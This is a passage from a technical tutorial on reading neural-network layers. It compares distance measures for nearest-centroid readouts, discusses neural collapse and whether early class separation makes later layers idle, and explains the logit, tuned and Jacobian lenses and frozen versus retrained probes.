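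### What the comparisons found

The best-known comparison favours Euclidean distance. Snell and colleagues trained image networks to recognise new classes from a few labelled photographs, using either Euclidean or cosine distance throughout. With five labelled photographs for each of five new classes, the best Euclidean network was 68.2% accurate and its cosine counterpart 51.5%. They suggested that class averages suit Euclidean distance better because the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to a class's examples. This can't fully explain the result, because Euclidean distance also led by 5.5 percentage points with one photograph per class, where there is nothing to average.

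Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste (2018), in *TADAM*, found a different cause. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so a softmax applied directly to cosines cannot produce confident predictions. With 20 classes, even a cosine of 1 for the right class and −1 for all the others gives the right class a probability of only 28%. Training therefore keeps adjusting the network to fit examples it already classifies correctly. Oreshkin and colleagues multiplied the cosines by a constant chosen on separate validation data, and nearly all of the gap disappeared. The table gives accuracy on five new classes with five labelled images each.

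| Image collection and number of classes per training task | Euclidean (%) | Cosine (%) | Cosine times a constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet, 5 | 67.7 | 54.5 | 68.2 |
| mini-ImageNet, 20 | 68.9 | 53.9 | 68.1 |
| FC100, 5 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 51.0 |
| FC100, 20 | 50.3 | 37.1 | 49.6 |

On a frozen layer, multiplying every cosine by the same positive constant doesn't change which is largest. The improvement must therefore come from training, so Snell and colleagues' result gives little reason to prefer Euclidean distance for reading a network that is already trained.

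Other studies that trained networks with each distance also disagree about which works better. *Training neural audio classifiers with few data* (2018) reports that cosine distance did about 5% better on one collection of sounds once there were at least 20 examples, while Euclidean distance did much better on another once there were more than 10. In *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026), Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues replaced the output layer of image and language models with distances to learned class vectors. Cosine was the most reliable choice overall, though not in every model.

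Wertheimer, Tang and Hariharan (2022), in *Diagnosing and Remedying Shot Sensitivity with Cosine Few-Shot Learners*, came closer to isolating the readout because they applied both distances to the same trained networks. They classified images using one labelled example per class, then replaced those examples and counted how many predictions stayed the same. In a network trained with Euclidean distance and 32 images per class, 32% of predictions stayed the same under the Euclidean rule and 40% under the cosine rule. In a network trained with cosine distance, the figures were 32% and 51%. They attribute the greater stability to the cosine boundaries, which must all pass through the origin and so can move less. These figures do not measure accuracy, since a stable prediction can be wrong.

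Wertheimer and colleagues also tested a classifier that applied LayerNorm to its centroids. Its scores generally fell between those of the pure Euclidean and pure cosine versions. Two studies that both report "Euclidean distance" can therefore be using rules that behave quite differently.

Cosine did better than Euclidean distance in two studies of nearest-neighbour readouts, which compare an activation with individual labelled examples instead of class averages. In one of them, *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, Schneider (2023) combined an image network's output with its outputs for the three training images whose hidden activations were closest. On a dataset with 100 classes, this raised one network's accuracy by 1.7 points with cosine and 0.6 with Euclidean distance, and another's by 1.0 with cosine and 0.4 with Euclidean. The neighbours had limited influence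 because the output for the image itself received 88% of the weight. Schneider suggests that cosine suits small datasets, where the examples lie far apart, and used Euclidean distance for the much larger ImageNet.

Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, classified handwritten digits by their single nearest neighbour. Using cosine distance rather than Euclidean helped most on sparse codes, which describe an image as a combination of a few learned patterns. They take this as a sign that the length of a sparse code is unstable. Even with cosine distance, the sparse codes did worse than the raw pixels.

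Cosine distance has the better record on fixed activations, but the evidence is limited. Schneider tested individual neighbours, as did Luther and Seung. Wertheimer and colleagues tested centroids made from one example each. None of these experiments shows which distance gives the more accurate readout when centroids average many examples at an intermediate layer.

### Mahalanobis distance

Both rules treat all coordinates alike, so both change when someone rescales a single unit. Mahalanobis distance takes the scatter of the data into account:

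d(h, c_k) = √[(h − c_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − c_k)]

When Σ is the average within-class covariance, this distance is Euclidean distance after whitening, so choosing the nearest centroid gives the discriminant rule from the previous section.

Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the units of measurement. Suppose that someone replaces every activation h with Mh, where M is any invertible matrix, and re-estimates the covariance. The centroids become Mc_k and the covariance becomes MΣMᵀ. The new squared distance is

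(h − c_k)ᵀMᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹M(h − c_k) = (h − c_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − c_k)

so every choice stays the same. Multiplying one unit by 100 therefore has no effect, and a coordinate with a large spread within each class loses its dominance. Moving the origin has no effect either, because only differences enter the formula. The length of h still matters, as it does for Euclidean distance.

The main difficulty, as with discriminant analysis, is estimating Σ. With few examples, many directions appear to have almost no scatter, and Σ⁻¹ gives them very large weights unless the researcher adds a constant to the diagonal of Σ.

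Mahalanobis distance has not done especially well in comparisons where networks were trained with the distance being tested. Snell and colleagues tried a related idea, learning a separate variance for every coordinate of each class, and saw no gain. Miller-Golub and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance often gave well-separated clusters but required the most computation and made training less stable on hard tasks. In both studies, training could adapt the networks' activations to the distance. The intermediate layers of an ordinary classifier are not trained this way, so correcting for scatter may help much more there.

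The correction also changes what the curve measures. A high Mahalanobis score, like a high probe score, shows that the class is linearly accessible, but gives less evidence that raw distances to the class averages separate the classes.

A cosine between two probes' weight vectors should use the activation covariance Σ, whereas a distance between activations uses Σ⁻¹. The weighting is reversed because, if a unit's values become 100 times larger, a probe needs a weight 100 times smaller to produce the same score. Ying and colleagues used the covariance of all examples, without separating the classes. In one language model, the resulting similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well truthfulness probes ranked examples from new datasets, compared with 44% for the ordinary cosine.

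### How to report the distance

For others to be able to repeat a measurement of nearest-centroid accuracy by layer, a report needs to specify the distance, the activations used, and any centring or scaling, as in "cosine distance to class averages; residual stream after each block, before normalisation, at the last token; mean of the class centroids subtracted; no standardisation." Researchers should compute the averages and any scaling from the fitting examples alone, separately at each layer, and apply them unchanged to the held-out examples.

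Since the centroids are already available, plotting accuracy under both distances takes little extra work. It also helps to report the share of held-out inputs on which the two rules disagree, because rules with equal accuracy can make different predictions. If only the Euclidean rule is right on 10% of the inputs and only the cosine rule is right on another 10%, the two accuracy curves coincide at that layer even though the rules disagree on at least 20% of the inputs.

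When the curves separate, a few further measurements can narrow down the cause:

- Subtract the mean of the centroids and recompute the cosine curve. The Euclidean curve cannot move, so any change comes from the choice of origin.
- Scale the centred centroids to equal length and recompute the Euclidean curve. The two rules must now agree, so the change in the Euclidean curve shows how much the centroid lengths mattered.
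- Standardise each coordinate, or remove the few with the largest variance, and recompute both curves. A large change means that the original curves depended heavily on the scale of individual coordinates.

A researcher who tries several distances and keeps the most accurate one should choose it on examples separate from those used to report accuracy, as when choosing the best layer. Using different distances at different layers would make the accuracy curve hard to interpret, since a rise between two layers could come from the change of distance.

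## Does early class separation mean the later layers do nothing?

The accuracy of a linear probe or a nearest-centroid readout often levels off well before a network's last layer. It is tempting to conclude that the remaining layers do nothing. The reasoning has three steps:

1. At layer k, a simple readout already separates the classes.
2. So someone could attach a classifier at layer k and do without the later layers.
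3. So the later layers are idle in the network as it stands.

The first step is a measurement, and the second follows from it for examples like those measured. The third doesn't follow, because the network still computes its actual output through the later layers.

### Neural collapse at the last hidden layer

The best-documented case of class separation is at the end of the network. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after the training error had reached zero, and studied the last hidden layer, which feeds the output layer. In three types of network and on seven datasets, they found four tendencies that they named neural collapse:

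- Within-class variability shrinks towards zero, so that all training examples of a class end up close to their centroid.
- The centroids, measured from their common mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1).
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's centroid, up to a common scale.
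- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest centroid.

For three classes, the second tendency puts the centroids at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120° apart. For ten classes, the angle is about 96°.

The second and third tendencies nearly suffice to produce the fourth. Let μ be the mean of the centroids and m_k = c_k − μ. Measured from μ, the nearest-centroid score derived earlier is m_k·(h − μ) − ½‖m_k‖², and its last term drops out when the centroids are equally long. The output layer computes w_k·h + b_k, where the third tendency makes w_k = a·m_k, with the same positive number a for all classes. Its score is therefore

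a·m_k·(h − μ) + (w_k·μ + b_k)

The term in brackets is the class's average score. If this average is the same for every class, both rules rank the classes by m_k·(h − μ) and agree on every activation. An output layer fitted by least squares meets this condition when the classes are equally common, because its biases make every average score equal to 1/C.

In this derivation, the two rules agree because the centroids line up with the output weights. The agreement doesn't depend on tight classes, which instead make the shared prediction correct on the training examples.

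Real networks may only approach this state. Li and colleagues report that inspecting the feature layers of trained networks does not support the idea that each class shrinks to a single point.

### Effective depth

*On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) defines a measure of how early a network separates the classes. The network's ε-effective depth is the first layer at which the nearest-centroid readout, using Euclidean distance, misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the training examples. If no layer qualifies, the effective depth is the total number of layers, L.

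The effective depth depends on ε. Suppose the readout's training error is 40%, 12%, 4%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 0.3% at six successive layers. The effective depth is then 3 for ε = 5%, 4 for ε = 2% and 5 for ε = 1%.

Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In networks with at least eight hidden layers, the readout was about 100% accurate on the training images from the eighth layer on, however many layers followed. For a given ε, the effective depth was almost the same in shallower and deeper networks, so the extra layers in deeper networks came after the training classes were already separate. They found the same pattern on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and in fully connected networks.

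Galanti and colleagues then replaced some of the training labels with random ones. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 2%, the effective depth rose from 5 to 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random. On the digits, with ε = 1%, it rose from 5 to 10, the highest value possible for that network, when only 2% of the labels were random. They interpret the rise as a sign that harder tasks take more layers, and use it to estimate how well a network will do on new data.

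The threshold may explain much of the jump on the digits. A readout that put every digit in its true class would still disagree with about 1.8% of the training labels, which exceeds ε = 1%, because only one random label in ten happens to be right. Layers 5 to 9 may therefore have separated the true digits as well as before, with only the last layers fitting the wrong labels. Galanti and colleagues reported a similar pattern, in which centroid readouts at intermediate layers tended to resist corrupted labels better than the network did. If the true classes did separate that early, the later layers were memorising the wrong labels.

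Galanti and colleagues at one point call the top layers "redundant", but they are imagining a nearest-centroid classifier replacing them. This is the second step of the argument above, not the third.

### What changes after the classes separate

Once accuracy reaches 100%, it cannot rise further, even if the activations keep changing. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, tracked the separate parts of neural collapse through the layers of three image networks. Within-class variability generally fell through the early layers and then levelled off, but the angles between class centroids kept widening through all the layers.

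Wider angles between class centroids leave more room for error. Two centroids of length 1 at an angle of 60° are 1 apart, so each is 0.5 from the boundary between them. At 120° they are 1.73 apart, and each is 0.87 from the boundary. If every activation were within 0.4 of its centroid, the nearest-centroid readout would score 100% in both cases, but activations in the layer with the 120° angle could shift farther without being misclassified.

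Parker and colleagues also measured how often the class of the nearest centroid at each layer differed from the network's own prediction. This mismatch reached zero well before the last layer on two digit datasets, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They take zero mismatch at a layer to mean that all of the network's classification ability is already present there. This is true in the sense that a centroid readout at that layer could reproduce the network's predictions on those images, all of which came from the training set.

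Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, measured the same mismatch on training and test data for image networks and for a version of BERT trained on four two-class language tasks. They report that the mismatch falls with depth and that agreement can begin several layers before the output. Adding a training penalty that pulled activations at chosen intermediate layers towards their class averages lowered the mismatch at almost every layer. The depth at which classes separate therefore depends on the training objective as well as on task difficulty.

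A readout's agreement with the network's predictions is better evidence about whether the network uses the class signal than its agreement with the labels, but it is still a correlation. As with the disconnected unit, a readout could match every prediction while relying on activations the network doesn't use.

### A layer can be replaceable without being idle

A small example shows why the third step does not follow from the second. A network's first layer produces the activation (0, 1) for every input of class A and (1, 0) for every input of class B. Its second layer swaps the two numbers. The output layer uses the first number as the score for A and the second as the score for B. The classes are perfectly separated after the first layer, so the effective depth is 1 for any ε.

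| Change to the network | Output for class A | Output for class B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | 100 |
| Cut after the first layer and fit a new output layer there | A | B | 100 |
| Delete the second layer and keep the old output layer | B | A | 0 |

The second layer adds no information about the class and doesn't make the class easier to decode. But deleting the layer reverses every answer, because training fitted the output layer to the numbers after that layer had swapped them.

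Cutting a network at layer k and attaching a new head tests whether the class is accessible at that layer. A layer-wise accuracy curve already shows the result, since each readout on the curve is such a head. Deleting a layer while keeping all other weights unchanged tests whether the existing network depends on that layer. Training a shorter network from scratch tests whether the task needs the extra depth. The existing network can depend on the deleted layer even if the class is accessible at layer k and a shorter network can learn the task.

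#### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) show the same contrast in trained networks in *The Tunnel Effect*. They placed a linear probe on every layer of several image classifiers and looked for the first layer at which the probe reached 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers before that point the extractor and the layers after it the tunnel.

| Network | Number of layers | Image collection | First layer at 95% of final accuracy | First layer at 98% of final accuracy |
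|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the choice of threshold moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers. In fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of depth, so extra layers only lengthened the tunnel. This agrees with Galanti and colleagues' result, although one group trained probes and the other used centroids.

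Masarczyk and colleagues describe the tunnel as having "a minimal impact on the overall performance", but one of their experiments complicates this description. The weights of VGG-19's tunnel layers had changed much less during training than those of the extractor. When the researchers reset the tunnel weights to their values before training, the network performed significantly worse. They conclude that even these small changes play an important role. The near-flat probe curve therefore had not shown how much the network's output depended on the trained weights.

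Resetting a layer to its initial weights disrupts the network more than deleting it, because the reset layer still transforms the activations and passes them on in a form that later layers were not trained on. The drop therefore shows that the network depends on what the tunnel layers learned, but it doesn't measure how much those layers improve the classification.

The tunnel layers also remove information. In the fully connected network and VGG-19, activations in the tunnel came to vary along only about as many directions as there were classes. Masarczyk and colleagues also fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes to networks trained on CIFAR-10. In most experiments, the accuracy of these probes peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and declined inside it. Probe accuracy for the original classes would plateau across the same layers.

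#### Early exit and layer removal

Early exit uses the second step to save computation. Engineers attach readouts to several layers of a network and run the layers in order. As soon as a readout's confidence passes a set threshold, the system returns that readout's answer and skips the remaining layers. If 60% of inputs exit a 12-layer network after layer 4 and the rest go through all 12, the average input passes through 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 layers, a saving of 40%.

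A successful early exit shows that the new readout can replace the later layers on the inputs that exit early, but it doesn't test what those layers contribute when they run. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough either, since an early readout and the full network can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs.

Layer removal takes out a layer and connects its neighbours. In a plain network, the sizes of the neighbouring layers may not match. In a residual network, including any transformer, removing a block leaves out the update it would have added, so the block's input passes unchanged to the next block. If that input has length 50 and the update has length 1, the removal changes the next block's input by only about 2% of its length. This helps explain why a residual network might survive a deletion that would ruin a plain one.

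But a small update can change the network's prediction. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 0.1 in the final scores, and the update contributed 0.3 to that lead. If every later block made the same contribution as before, removing the update would put the rival ahead by 0.2. In practice, the later blocks would also receive a different input, so their contributions would change too.

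Engineers often retrain the shortened network to recover lost accuracy. If accuracy recovers, the remaining layers can learn the task without the deleted layer, but they may have learned to do what it used to do. To find out whether the original network depended on the layer, researchers need to measure accuracy after deleting it and before retraining.

### Training images and new images

Effective depth is based on errors on training examples. Once a network has fitted its training set, a nearest-centroid readout at a late layer may classify those examples perfectly but still classify new ones poorly.

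Networks trained on random labels are the extreme case. Galanti and colleagues note that earlier experiments found neural collapse even in these networks. The nearest-centroid readout at the last hidden layer can then reach 100% accuracy on the training set, while every readout stays at chance on new examples.

With real labels, the gap is smaller but still matters. In an interview for AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), researchers said that collapse also occurs on test data, "but at a much slower rate". By contrast, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, report that the test activations of an 18-layer ResNet failed to collapse on CIFAR-10. They also describe several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data coincided with worse performance on test data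 or on new tasks.

So a training curve that levels off at layer k supports even the second step only for the training examples. Anyone who wants to use a classifier attached there on new inputs needs the held-out curve, computed from examples that neither the network nor the readout was trained on.

### When the answer settles for a single input

A curve averages over inputs, some of which may be easy to classify at an early layer and others only at the end. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, defined a depth for each input. At every layer they probed, they classified the input by a vote among the 30 training examples with the closest activations. An input's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the winning class always matches the network's final prediction. If the winning classes at six layers are cat, dog, cat, dog,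 dog and dog, and the network predicts "dog", the prediction depth is 4. The match at layer 2 doesn't count because the winning class changes at layer 3.

Across many trained networks, predictions with low depth were more often correct. They also changed less when Baldock and colleagues retrained the network from different starting weights and on different subsets of the data. An image's depth could differ greatly depending on whether the image was in the training set.

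Baldock and colleagues describe the prediction as "effectively" made at this depth. Strictly speaking, the input already determines an ordinary feed-forward network's output, since every later activation is a function of that input. Prediction depth is the point from which one simple readout agrees with the output at every later layer. It does not show that the later layers could be deleted. Baldock and colleagues do not claim this, and they would not expect a network with its later layers frozen to generalise well.

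One of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea that the later layers do nothing. They picked 100 CIFAR-10 images whose class settled early when the image was in the training set but late when it was not. When these images were held out, the vote among neighbours at layer 4 of an 18-layer ResNet was right for 98% of them, but the full network was right for only 25%. The images were chosen to be unusual, so the figures are a poor guide to typical accuracy. But if the later layers had merely passed on the result of the layer 4 vote, the network would have been right on nearly all of them.

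In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the training images random labels. The votes for these images tended to match their original classes at earlier layers and their wrongly assigned classes at later layers. This supports the explanation suggested above for the rise in effective depth with random labels.

### Coarse classes separate before fine ones

The layer at which probe accuracy levels off also depends on which classes the probes distinguish. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, trained two sets of linear probes on ResNet-152, a 152-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One set distinguished animals from objects, and its accuracy levelled off around layer 124. The other distinguished 300 of the fine classes, such as particular dog breeds, and its accuracy reached its maximum only after layer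 151. In a 24-block vision transformer, the corresponding points were around block 11 and block 18.

Probes for the fine classes, which ResNet-152 has to tell apart, were still improving over its last 28 layers. A researcher who had probed only for animals and objects might have concluded that those layers did nothing.

Doimo also examined the 30 nearest neighbours of each image. At layer 142, on average only 10% of them shared the image's fine class. The share rose to about 20% at layer 145, 50% at layer 148 and 70% at layer 151. Linear probes for the same classes had improved almost steadily through the network, so the late jump appears only in the nearest-neighbour readout. Before the jump, most images fell into two large groups, one mainly of animals and one mainly of objects. These groups then split into smaller ones, such as birds, insects and ships, and finally into single classes.

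Doimo took all the images from the network's own training set. The probes were tested on images they had not been fitted to, but the network had already learned the labels of those images. The fine classes might separate less sharply, or at different layers, on images outside the training set.

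## Reading a middle layer with the network's own output layer

Researchers fit a linear probe or a set of centroids separately to each layer, so each readout is suited to its layer. They can also apply the network's own output layer directly to a middle layer's activation. This narrower test checks whether the class is already in the format that the output layer reads. Except at the last layer, this is not the network's native readout, because it skips the layers in between.

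### The logit lens

The best-known version is the logit lens for language models, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes three steps:

1. Store the residual stream h_ℓ after block ℓ at one token position.
2. Apply the normalisation that the network uses just before its output layer.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix W_U, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary.

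LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

Each block adds an update to the residual stream, so the network's real scores are W_U norm(h_ℓ + all later updates). The logit lens sets those later updates to zero, so it shows what the network would output without the blocks after ℓ.

In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the top guesses converged gradually on the model's final answer and often came close well before the last layer. In one exception, the model had to repeat the rare word "plasma" from earlier in the text, and the word became the top guess only in the last few layers. This late rise shows when the activation at the last position began to yield "plasma" as the top guess, not when the network first had access to the word.

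The method works as well as it does because all blocks add to the same vector, which tends to keep the format stable but doesn't guarantee it. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate its activations at every layer and still perform the same computation, and the logit lens would then produce nonsense.

Some real networks come close to that. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top guess from this readout was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readout also systematically favoured certain tokens. Averaged over many texts, its distribution differed from the model's final output distribution by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

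A constant shift alone can cause such a failure. Suppose the output layer, applied to a middle layer, gives classes A and B scores of (3, 1) on every A input and (3, 2) on every B input. It therefore predicts A for every input. The later layers add (−1.5, 0) to the scores of every input, so the final scores are (1.5, 1) on A inputs and (1.5, 2) on B inputs, and the network classifies every input correctly.

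### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the activation through a learned affine map:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ can supply a constant shift like the one above, and the matrix A_ℓ can undo a rotation. Each layer has its own A_ℓ and b_ℓ, while the network's output matrix stays fixed. For the largest GPT-2, with 1,600 numbers per activation and 50,257 tokens, A_ℓ has about 2.6 million entries, whereas a separate output matrix for each layer would have about 80 million entries per layer.

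The training target is the network's final output distribution p. If q is the lens's distribution, training minimises the average of

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The true next token does not appear in this formula. If the network gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9, the ideal lens does the same. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that the lens would have no incentive to learn more than the network has learned, as a probe trained on true labels might.

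The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models. Using it can also change the layer at which a computation first appears. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a small model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The components that promote "worst" are legible from layer 3 with the tuned lens, but look like noise before layer 9 with the logit lens.

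The correction does not always help. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the vectors that image encoders feed into language models. The share of interpretable vectors was 1.8 percentage points higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens in one pair of models, and lower in the other three. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), switching lenses made little difference to a layer-by-layer comparison of models, though this was an exploratory check with a single training run.

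*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a map fitted to predict the final layer learns whatever tends to follow from the current activation. If the activation represents basketball, the map may also produce associated ideas that only later layers would compute. An early match with the final answer could then be the map's prediction of what the network will compute, rather than something the network has already computed.

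Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the tuned lens and replaced the activation's value along each direction with its average. Directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the network's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at one layer of Pythia 410M. This is some evidence that the lens was not relying on directions that the network ignores. The lens could still have been combining the directions differently from the network.

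### What a gap between the curves means

Both lenses are nearly linear readouts when the task is to choose among a fixed set of class tokens, because rescaling a vector, as RMSNorm does, cannot change which score is highest. The best possible linear probe is therefore at least as accurate as either lens, just as it is with the nearest-centroid readout. This is only approximately true with LayerNorm, which adds a constant. If a lens clearly beats a probe on the same labels, the probe most likely had too few training examples.

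In the more common gap, the probe succeeds and the borrowed output layer fails. The class is then readable, but not in the format the output layer works with. The network may still use the signal. In the earlier network whose second layer swaps two numbers, a probe on the first layer scores 100% and the borrowed output layer scores 0%, yet the network's correct answers depend entirely on that signal.

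Comparing the probe, the logit lens and the tuned lens narrows the possible explanations. If the tuned lens succeeds where the logit lens fails, an affine change of format explains the difference. If only the probe succeeds, the class may be irrelevant to the output, or later layers may combine it nonlinearly with other information.

A high logit lens score is somewhat better evidence that the network uses a class signal than a high probe score is, because the signal the lens detects is already in a form that affects the output. Later blocks may still cancel or outweigh that signal, and only an intervention can rule this out.

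### Projecting image tokens onto class embeddings

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the same idea to image classifiers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps one vector for each, called an image token. Most also have a separate class token, and the output matrix E, with one row per class, turns its final vector into class scores. Vilas and colleagues multiplied E by the vectors of all tokens at all blocks:

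p = E x

They then recorded the correct class's rank, counting from 0 for the highest-scoring class. Their score is 1 − rank / (number of classes).

In all seven networks, the average score rose with depth. At the last block, the correct class ranked first for 52% to 90% of image tokens, depending on the network, even though most of the networks had never applied E to image tokens during training. In ViT-B/32, the network studied most closely, the figure was 60.7%, but it fell to 0.12% when image tokens were prevented from attending to one another, so a token's own patch was almost never enough to produce the correct class.

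The correct class was often readable from the image tokens even when the network misclassified the image. ViT-B/32 classified 81.7% of images correctly, but 95.6% had at least one image token for which the correct class ranked first. Since only 4.4% of images lacked such a token and the network misclassified 18.3%, at least three quarters of the misclassified images had one. The test is lenient because one token is enough, even if others point just as strongly to a wrong class.

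Vilas and colleagues also trained linear probes for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, using ten examples per class. The probes were generally more accurate than the projection in some of the inner layers. The researchers then tested which method better identified the tokens that mattered to the network's predictions, by removing tokens in order of importance and measuring the network's accuracy. Only the projection's importance scores significantly predicted which tokens mattered.

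That result favours projecting through the network's own output layer, but the comparison was uneven. For the projection, Vilas and colleagues computed how the class score would change if the class token paid more attention to each image token. For the probes, they used only how well the class could be decoded from each token. The projection's advantage may therefore come partly from measuring the effect of attention.

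### The true label or the network's own answer

A readout's target can be either the true label or the class that the network predicts. These can differ, as in the network with the disconnected unit. There, u determines the output and is right for 80 of 100 inputs, while v always matches the true class but has no effect on the output.

| Readout | Matches the true label (%) | Matches the network's output (%) |
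|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true labels (reads v) | 100 | 80 |
| Probe trained on the network's output (reads u) | 80 | 100 |
| Borrowed output layer (reads u) | 80 | 100 |

The targets differ only on the 20 inputs that the network gets wrong, and no readout can match both targets on any of those inputs. For a network that is 99% accurate, the two curves would nearly coincide, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart should plot the results for misclassified inputs separately.

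Scoring a readout against the true label instead of the model's own output can reverse the direction of its curve across layers. Belrose and colleagues gave language models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. The tuned lens matched the true label best at an early layer and fell to chance at the final one. Its agreement with the model's own output, however, must reach 100% at the final layer, because that output is then being compared with itself.

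In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight language models 500 factual questions each and studied only the errors, meaning cases where the first token of the correct answer was not the model's top prediction. They called that token readable if its highest probability in the middle layers exceeded that of every decoy. Each question had up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of answers to similar questions. With eight decoys, a random guess would pick the correct token about 11% of the time.

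| Readout | Errors with a readable correct answer, range over eight models (%) |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8 |
| Tuned lens, fitted by regression | 33.3–42.5 |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 27.2–30.8 |
| Same probe trained on random answers | 10.0–14.9 |
| All of the first three readouts | 9.8–16.0 |

The first three readouts succeed on similar numbers of questions, but often on different ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three succeeded on 13.4% of errors, well above the 4.6% expected if they were independent but far below the 30% to 43% for each readout individually. A claim that a model "had" the right answer to a particular question therefore depends heavily on the readout used.

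The model also wasn't necessarily close to giving the correct answer when that answer was readable with the logit lens. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final activation to give the correct token as much support as successful answers typically had. Among errors with similar initial gaps between the correct token and its strongest rival, this edit worked 7 to 16 points less often when the answer had been readable with the logit lens. The difference was statistically clear in five of the eight models.

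### Choices that change what a lens shows

Lens results also depend on which tokens count as possible answers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) uses the logit lens on models that judge news stories by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token is often an ordinary word. If a layer gives "the" a probability of 0.4, A 0.02 and B 0.01, the lens gives no valid answer over the full vocabulary, but it picks A with probability 0.67 when only A and B are counted. The paper reports both versions, which agree on the large effects but differ on the sign of a small one.

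It is easy to normalise the last layer's activation twice by mistake, because common software returns it already normalised. An earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's study made this error. The top token then matched the model's real output on only 16% to 88% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. Checking that the lens reproduces the network's output at the last layer would catch the error.

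A newer method changes the target as well as the map. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which replaces A_ℓ with

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over a thousand texts and all pairs of positions with t′ at or after t. This matrix describes how a small change in the activation at one position affects the final activations there and at later positions. The lens therefore looks for words that the model might produce at any later point, as well as its next token. Its results are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

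According to the review of that paper, a version limited to the current position only slightly outperforms the logit lens in the quantitative tests, so most of the gain comes from the broader target. The reviewer reproduced the paper's core claims on a model with 27 billion parameters, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), reports much worse results on GPT-2. Even after tuning, the Jacobian lens's median rank in the early layers was about 400, roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens's. How well the method works may depend on the model's size or type.

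### Frozen and retrained probes

Researchers face a similar choice between keeping and refitting a readout when they intervene on a network. After the intervention, they can apply the probe they trained on the intact network unchanged (a frozen probe) or fit a new probe to the resulting activations (a retrained probe).

The disconnected unit shows what each can detect. The original probe predicts B when v is above 0.5.

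| Intervention | Frozen probe (%) | Retrained probe (%) | Network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Replace v with 1 − v | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Set v to 0 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Set u to 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Set both to 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Replacing v with 1 − v ruins the frozen probe's accuracy, but the retrained probe recovers completely because the intervention changes only the signal's format. Setting v to 0 destroys the better signal, so the retrained probe uses u instead. When both units are 0, they carry no information about the class. A drop in the frozen probe's accuracy therefore shows that its old rule no longer works, while the retrained probe's accuracy shows how well a new linear rule can still recover the class.

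A frozen probe can also fail just because an intervention shifted all activations by the same amount. We can test for this by refitting the probe's constants b with its weights W held fixed. If accuracy returns, the original directions still separate the classes.

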